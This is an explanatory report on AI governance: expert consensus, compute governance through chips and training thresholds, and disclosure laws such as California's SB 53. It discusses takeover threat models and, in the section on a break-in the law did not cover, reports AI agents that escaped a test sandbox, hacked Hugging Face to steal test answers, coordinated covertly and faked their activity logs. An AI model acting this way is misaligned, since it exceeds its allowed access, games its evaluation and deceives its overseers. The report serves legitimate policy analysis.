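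Newer surveys are less useful for ranking measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, found that even the lowest-rated measures had feasibility ratings of at least 91%, so these ratings do little to distinguish them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 experts but ranks risks instead of measures. Its panel disagreed especially about subjects such as misalignment and the centralisation of power, which have no historical record on which to base estimates. The researchers suggest a separate study of how effective and practical the measures are.

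In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts. They disagreed about almost everything, but almost all of them thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI. People who agree on that can still want opposite policies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is closer to agreement on a specific measure, but slowing and stopping are different policies, and neither may have had majority support on its own.

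### Joint statements

Joint statements can attract many more signatures, usually by asking each person to agree to less. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of American voters agreed with the same wording in a July 2023 poll, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

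The sentence names no measure, so it can't show that any particular measure is robust. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts objections to it and to other public letters from 2023 that called for a pause. Critics pointed out that some of the main signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. Almost all the critics thought the letters neglected harms that AI was already causing.

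*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is far more detailed. It updates a 2025 edition that grew out of a conference in Singapore. The writers started with proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and similar documents, then revised the text over several rounds of comments from a 14-member steering committee and the conference participants. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

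The Singapore text excludes AI policy, which helps explain how so many rivals could agree. A Chinese company and an American one can both endorse research into better tests for loss of control without agreeing on what should happen when a model fails.

Chinese and Western scientists signed a firmer text in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It sets "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin took part in the dialogues and also sit on the Singapore steering committee, so the two texts are not independent evidence of agreement.

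In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies make one request of the US government, to support international work on the technology and institutions that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI research. Pacing here means delaying AI of a given capability. Unlike the 2023 sentence, the request specifies who should act and what they should build, but it doesn't specify when these tools should be used, for how long, or who should decide.

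Accounts differ on whether the AI employees who petitioned the US government were asking for a slowdown. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the signatories wanted the option to slow down later and were not asking for a slowdown now. A day later, ABC11, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development.

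*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), looks for agreement on aims. It argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both a way of coexisting with it that preserves people's meaningful agency and a global security architecture stable enough for people to build that coexistence, and that each depends on the other. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation at Fudan University, highlights the paper's claim that the United States and China have a common interest in keeping the power to decide their own futures. Even if they do share that interest, they could still disagree about how to protect it. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), China was calling pacing a "Cold War tactic" by September.

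### From agreement to robustness

In comments beneath the pacing letter, signatories give quite different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants the world to slow a race towards an intelligence explosion. Edward Hughes of Inherent wants time to understand how society changes when many people use advanced AI together. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, worries that international competition will leave ever smaller margins for error. These concerns correspond roughly to fast, gradual and multipolar dangers, and a measure that reduced all three dangers would hold up in all three scenarios.

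Agreement is harder to maintain when people's reasons for supporting a measure call for different versions of it. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports pacing because slower AI development would go more smoothly and therefore progress faster. Someone with that aim would presumably end a slowdown once it stopped helping progress, which might be when Gao most wanted to keep it. Such a coalition could build the tools for a slowdown together, then split the first time anyone proposed using them.

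The letter also has a selection problem, because everyone who signed it works for a frontier AI company. They know the technology well, but a slowdown that binds every company also protects whichever one is ahead. *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar objection to an essay on pacing that Amodei published that September. Karpf argued that the public cannot count on the AI industry to restrain itself and that Amodei's proposals do not work when examined in detail. Amodei had compared monitoring by METR, an independent evaluator, to bank supervision, but bank supervisors can rely on government penalties.

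People who disagree about AI's future can also share a mistaken forecast. The joint essay included a prediction, shared by both sides, that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year, by July 2026, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI was writing beneath the pacing letter about AI that makes breakthroughs at the frontier of mathematics, which put the prediction in doubt for at least that field.

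Still, agreement between opponents removes some dependence on the scenario, as the invented measure C from the earlier table illustrates. C reduced the risk by 5 points in the fast scenario and 3 in the gradual one, but increased it by 2 in the multipolar one. Suppose one forecaster gives these scenarios probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The first expects C to reduce the risk by 3.2 points and the second by 2.4. Any weighted average of their forecasts falls between those figures, so a government can expect C to reduce the risk without deciding which forecaster to believe, provided that both are right about what C does in each scenario.

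The guarantee covers only forecasts that lie between the two. A third person who puts the multipolar scenario at 0.8 and the others at 0.1 each would expect C to increase the risk by 0.8 points. The joint essay has a similar gap. *AI 2027* warns mainly of a fast takeover, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow change with people still in control, so neither side started from the fear of a gradual takeover. Both could therefore welcome the spread of AI through the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues see as the way people lose their bargaining power.

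## Governing AI through computing power

Compute governance is the most developed application of the bottleneck argument, with the supply of specialised AI chips as the bottleneck. Governments restrict who may buy the chips, track where they are, or set rules that apply once a developer has used a certain amount of computing power, or compute. Some of these measures are already law.

### Why chips are a point of control

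*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes three properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs a lot of hardware and electricity. It is excludable because a government can stop a buyer from getting advanced chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because anyone with the right records can count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

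A few companies make virtually all high-end AI chips in a handful of factories, and only a few suppliers provide the chips' high-bandwidth memory and the machines that print the finest circuits. An authority that watches those factories can learn about nearly every new chip before anyone installs it.

The computation used in a training run equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) per second. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and almost eight years to perform 10²⁶. With 100,000 chips, 10²⁶ would take 29 days. A regulator who knows the size of a cluster can therefore estimate how large a training run it can complete in a given time.

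Chips are a much weaker point of control once a model has been trained. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model requiring 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

### Export controls

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it added more restrictions a year later. The restrictions apply to chips above set performance levels and to the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants export licences.

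The government has since loosened some controls and tightened others. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS stopped presuming in January 2026 that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers applications case by case, under strict conditions that include safeguards against remote access. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but don't appear to have changed China's push to build its own AI hardware.

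A company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing time in another country. In May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

The Commerce Department went further on 16 November with a rule described in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule adds restrictions on supplying data centres in the embargoed countries, and it requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because the Commerce Secretary saw a higher than normal risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get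 the licences. The department used an emergency procedure that let it skip the usual public comment.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Developers adapt their algorithms to weaker hardware, and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

### Checking where the chips are

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Such estimates are very uncertain. Investigators and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but nobody knows whether these account for half of the trade or a tenth.

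Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who had worked with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen to study ways of checking a chip's location. They compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They judged that only physical inspections and a geolocation method based on "pings" were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still considers inspections useful for following up on suspicious results.

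In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, as long as the secret key that identifies the chip never leaves it. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that this would give only a rough, country-level location, but that BIS currently has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that a software-only version looks feasible and fairly cheap, and that a central register of chips would make it more useful.

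The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported AI chips. The Commerce Department would choose among options such as pings and on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would make the first checks compulsory a year after enactment, instead of the earlier 180 days, and that stronger ones might take about four years. Rehman also objects to the bill's call for "periodic" audits, arguing that inspectors need to arrive at random or with very little notice so that nobody can move the evidence.

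The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, and legislators were negotiating over whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a set of bills restricting chip sales to China to the defence bill.

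A location check can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve a US company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China.

### Registering clusters and setting thresholds

To find out what the chips are doing, a government can require the operators of large clusters to report them. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required this for clusters with very fast internal networking and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can run such a system, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if an operator had something to hide.

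Cloud companies already record much of what a regulator would need, including chip-hours, power use and network traffic, because they use it for billing. In one set of tests, software using such data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and a customer could also split a job across several providers.

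Training thresholds apply to the model instead of the cluster. The strictest threshold covered here comes from an international agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Regulators presume "systemic risk"; the developer must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
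| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The model counts as a frontier model, and the developer must publish safety information | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | The developer had to report to the government | Revoked |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | 10²⁴ | Countries prohibit the training run | Proposal |

The first three rules use the threshold to decide which developers have extra duties. Scher and colleagues would use it to stop AI from becoming more capable, which requires much more control. In Barnett's outline of their plan, countries would move all but small clusters into monitored data centres and make sure new chips went only there. They would check one another's compliance and restrict research that could make the threshold ineffective, such as work on more efficient training. People could keep using existing models.

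### Hardware that reports or limits its use

Regulators currently depend on developers' own compute figures. On-chip metering would let the hardware keep the count, and Ansari compares three designs for it.

The cheapest option would adapt the performance counters already in H100 chips. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, and a chip's owner can access them through its built-in software, so they would offer little protection against cheating.

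Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block tracks an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and the chip needs a valid licence to keep working. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5%, of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

The remaining design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip. A single enclosure is easier to protect, but the whole design depends on it. No published work has addressed how much the design would slow the chip down.

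None of these designs had a working prototype for governance when Ansari reviewed them. By one estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to impose the system. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering, a standard similar to the one nuclear inspectors use.

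### How a threshold decays

Even a perfectly enforced threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a capability takes *C* FLOP to train today, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the capability takes *C*/*g*ᵗ FLOP, so the compute required falls to a threshold *T* after log(*C*/*T*)/log(*g*) years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁵ after about 15 months and 10²⁴ after about 31. Estimates of the rate vary widely. Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so the first tenfold drop would take about 25 months at the slowest rate and 7 at the fastest.

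In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

Whether such models fall below California's threshold depends on what computing power the law counts. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Kaplan's figure seems to be comparable. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A model can therefore be at the frontier in capability without being a "frontier model" in Californian law. The law would still cover Anthropic if the company had trained even one model above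 the threshold, but the company's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to models below it.

backslashN saw a problem for the plan in *AI 2040*, which makes algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors are monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute than people thought, a secret project can more easily stay below the size that inspectors watch. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan had written "most" models, so the strongest could have used more. Nesov also argued that what matters is the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶.

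A lower threshold lasts longer but covers more developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US threshold, saying that 10²⁵ was about a hundredth of what leading models use and that the rule could burden smaller companies. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests the gap is much smaller for most Claude models, although the rule could still raise costs for small companies.

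Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms reduce the loss, so such a limit would automatically account for some efficiency gains. But Kaplan notes that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

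### Whether limiting compute also slows algorithms

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so limiting compute might also slow the progress that makes thresholds less effective over time. To look for evidence of this, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the inventors of each one used in their published experiments.

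Many of the 36 algorithmic innovations Barnett studied needed very little compute. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount, often because they were faster ways of doing the same math. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

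The study probably understates how much compute this research takes. It leaves out failed experiments and the unpublished work of companies such as OpenAI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies use a lot of compute to find out which training methods work. The study also counts every innovation equally, so the half that a strict limit would have prevented could have supplied most of the gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises the question of whether the most valuable improvements depend on scale. If they work only in very large training runs, a limit on those runs would remove much of their benefit.

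The compute behind new innovations was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continued, the median innovation that needed a significant amount of compute would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a strict limit would then have more effect. But researchers with less compute would probably learn to use it more efficiently. Barnett's results help explain why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as setting a training threshold.

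### More capability after training

A developer can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more compute when it runs, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts and a computer can check the answers, a hundred independent attempts give it a 63% chance of finding a correct solution.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ with enough of this extra work. Neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US one accounts for it. Developers can also stay below a training threshold by fine-tuning, expanding or reusing parts of an existing model. Spreading a training run across many smaller clusters could make it harder to detect.

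Cloud companies could monitor how customers use models, and Ansari finds that the basic technology for 15 of 20 such controls is already in commercial use. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and people who run a model on their own hardware don't go through a cloud company. Inspecting individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

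### A fast takeover on chips already installed

An intelligence explosion could begin inside a company that has all the chips it needs. Export controls wouldn't apply, and location checks would show every chip where it should be. The AI systems could improve their successors through many small experiments before anyone started a training run large enough to require reporting. Hardware limits might interrupt the process, but only if they were already built into the company's chips.

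Defenders of compute governance reply that it has to work earlier, by preventing anyone from training a system that can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues designed their proposed agreement to do this. It relies on the assumptions that countries will adopt it in time and that nobody can train such a system with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, or with more than that on hidden chips.

Another reply is that automated researchers would still need compute for their experiments. Luuk similarly argues that intelligence can't shorten a laboratory test. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, with outside auditors checking the figures. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect the cap to be enough to prevent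 a takeover, and would use the year to put stronger measures in place. The delay would be shorter if automated researchers found many improvements that needed almost no compute, like the nine in Barnett's study.

### A gradual takeover without a forbidden training run

The companies in Kulveit and colleagues' account could replace their workers without breaking any compute rule, because the models were trained legally and run on chips that weren't smuggled. Rules for frontier developers would also not apply to most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute.

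The best case for compute governance here is that scarce chips make AI labour more expensive. Suppose a task costs £10 when a person does it and £6 when AI does. If a chip shortage doubles the cost of AI to £12, the employer keeps the person. But if the cost of running AI then halves every year, it is back to £6 after one year, so the shortage has to keep getting worse to protect the job. None of the rules in the table above is designed to create a worsening shortage, and a government that tried to do so would be holding back an industry its economy increasingly relied on.

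Controlling compute could also make a gradual takeover worse. When AI does most of the work, whoever allocates the chips controls something close to the workforce. A government with that power would depend on its citizens even less. Defenders of compute controls can reply that a public register of large clusters would at least show who was gaining this power, and that courts or several countries could share control.

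### A multipolar scenario with rival chip supplies

Export controls could keep a rival from catching up, leaving fewer states with comparable AI. But they also give the rival a reason to make its own chips, and checks built into American chips can't monitor Chinese ones. Once there are two advanced supply chains, neither country can limit the other's compute without its agreement. A flash war could also start between AI systems trained with far less compute than any threshold.

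Defenders of controls point out that a rival supply chain would take a long time to build, since new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Controls may therefore gain time even if they eventually fail, and a country could use that time to extend its lead or to negotiate.

Chip tracking intended to stop smuggling could also make a later treaty easier to verify. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and Rehman wants this to be compulsory to help with verification. Tracking would be most useful if it began soon, because inspectors would have trouble finding chips that were smuggled or sold without a record. Enough of those chips in one place could support a secret training run.

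## Requiring AI developers to disclose

Disclosure rules make developers share what they have learned about their models with regulators, the public or both. The developer may be the only one who knows that a model escaped from a test environment, or that it now does much of the work of building its successor. A register of chips can't reveal either fact, because it only shows how much compute a developer has.

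Disclosure reduces risk only if the developer reports a danger, someone checks the report, and someone with power acts on it. The developer must first notice the danger, which is hard if a model conceals its aims. Reviewers need enough skill and access to spot what is missing, and authorities need the legal power and time to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers report 80% of dangerous findings, reviewers recognise 70% of those, and authorities act in time on half of the ones they hear about. Authorities would then act in time on 28% of all dangerous findings. Perfect reporting would raise that only to 35%.

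Publication can also work without a regulator. A company may take more care if it knows that customers, journalists and its own staff will read its safety claims.

### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind it. Companies know most about the technology, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The aim is to collect evidence now to help legislators write better rules later.

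*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, places its main duties on frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and uses outside assessors. The company must follow its framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with its reasons for the change. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

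The law doesn't set a minimum quality for frameworks. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), noted that the law prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer can therefore comply more easily by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York and California require the same frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike California, New York has a new office within its financial regulator that can write more detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026.

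The EU AI Act's code of practice sets out companies' duties in detail, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, so the regulator sees more than the public does.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
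| Safety framework | Public | Public | To the AI Office |
| Report on each new model | Public | Public | To the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal deployment | Framework covers it; state receives regular risk summaries | Framework covers it; incident reports must mention it | Code covers risks before release; duties for models never released are unclear |
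| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle the most serious safety risks | None in the act itself | Workers who report breaches of the Act |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with $10 billion in revenue risks a fine of up to $300 million in the EU but only $1 million per violation in California. Only California's attorney general can sue for the state's penalty.

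New York's 72-hour deadline is less strict than it looks. Under the governor's approval memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that spent a month investigating before making that determination could still report on time. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident.

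### Models that the public never sees

SB 53 requires a model report only when a company makes a model available to others, so a company can keep a model internal indefinitely without one. The framework must still explain how the company manages the risks of internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default schedule is every three months, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing.

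*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that if reports are tied to assessments and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company can reduce what it has to report by testing less. The paper also criticises state laws that restrict what officials may do with the results. In California, officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law gives no similar permission for the internal-use summaries. It requires the emergency office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. As a result, a summary that reveals the start of an intelligence explosion could remain in an office that has no power to stop it.

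### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what a company leaves out. SB 53 bans retaliation against certain employees who tell a manager with authority over them, the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

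SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who trains models and sees something alarming may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a crime or a breach of SB 53, but much of what could go wrong with a frontier model would not break any law.

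### A break-in that the law did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated computing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' hacking skills. The agents used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a secret message board and about 700 joined the attack.

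Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI explained its role five days later. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

California, New York and Illinois define the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

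Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might meet parts of that definition but doubted it met all of them. In late August investigators from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. Officials would often need an investigation to answer such questions, but a developer's report is supposed to help them decide whether to investigate. Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or show that safeguards failed.

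A report under the current definition would also contain very little. It must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, but it doesn't have to include how hard the escape was, how long the company took to notice or whether similar events had happened before.

The outside investigation shows the limits of voluntary access. OpenAI let the investigators examine 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits.

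### Other evidence on compliance

The clearest allegation of a breach comes from the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promised in its May 2026 framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

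OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had published risk evaluations under an older internal framework, in which Astra reached the highest level for cyberattacks. But that framework has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so these evaluations can't fully replace the missing ones.

The case shows one way publication works. A nonprofit with no special access could compare a company's promise with its conduct, and SB 53 had made the promise legally binding. The nonprofit could not impose a penalty. That is up to the attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

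Nobody outside the state government can yet count the incident reports that developers have filed, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests and the first annual summary is not due until January 2027. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, rated 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition used different indicators and a different group of companies, so greater secrecy may not explain all of the fall. The scores predate SB 53, so they provide a baseline that later editions can use to help show whether the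 law made a difference.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies twice a year, has warned that many of them are quietly weakening their safety commitments, KQED reported. SB 53 lets companies weaken these commitments if they publish and justify the change.

### Federal law and new state rules

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. In June, two House members circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want to avoid a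 patchwork of state rules.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft went further and would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. Two weeks later, Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and KPMG (2026) considered it unclear which laws would survive.

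A federal law could improve disclosure if it added audits and the power to act, but a weak one that overrode state laws could leave less disclosure than there is now. To avoid duplication, SB 53 lets California accept a report made under federal rules if those rules are at least as strict as its own.

California is moving beyond disclosure. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, he announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

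### Disclosing how companies use their compute

None of these laws requires companies to disclose how much of their compute goes into building more capable AI. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project proposes that frontier companies report this regularly. Each company would divide its compute into categories such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no other chips.

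Auditors need to find all the chips because missing a small share of them can mean missing a large violation. For example, a company with 100,000 chips might agree to use at most 15% of them for AI research. It shows auditors 95,000 chips, of which 14,250, exactly 15%, are used for research. If it also uses the 5,000 hidden chips for research, the real total is 19,250, about a third more than the auditors believe.

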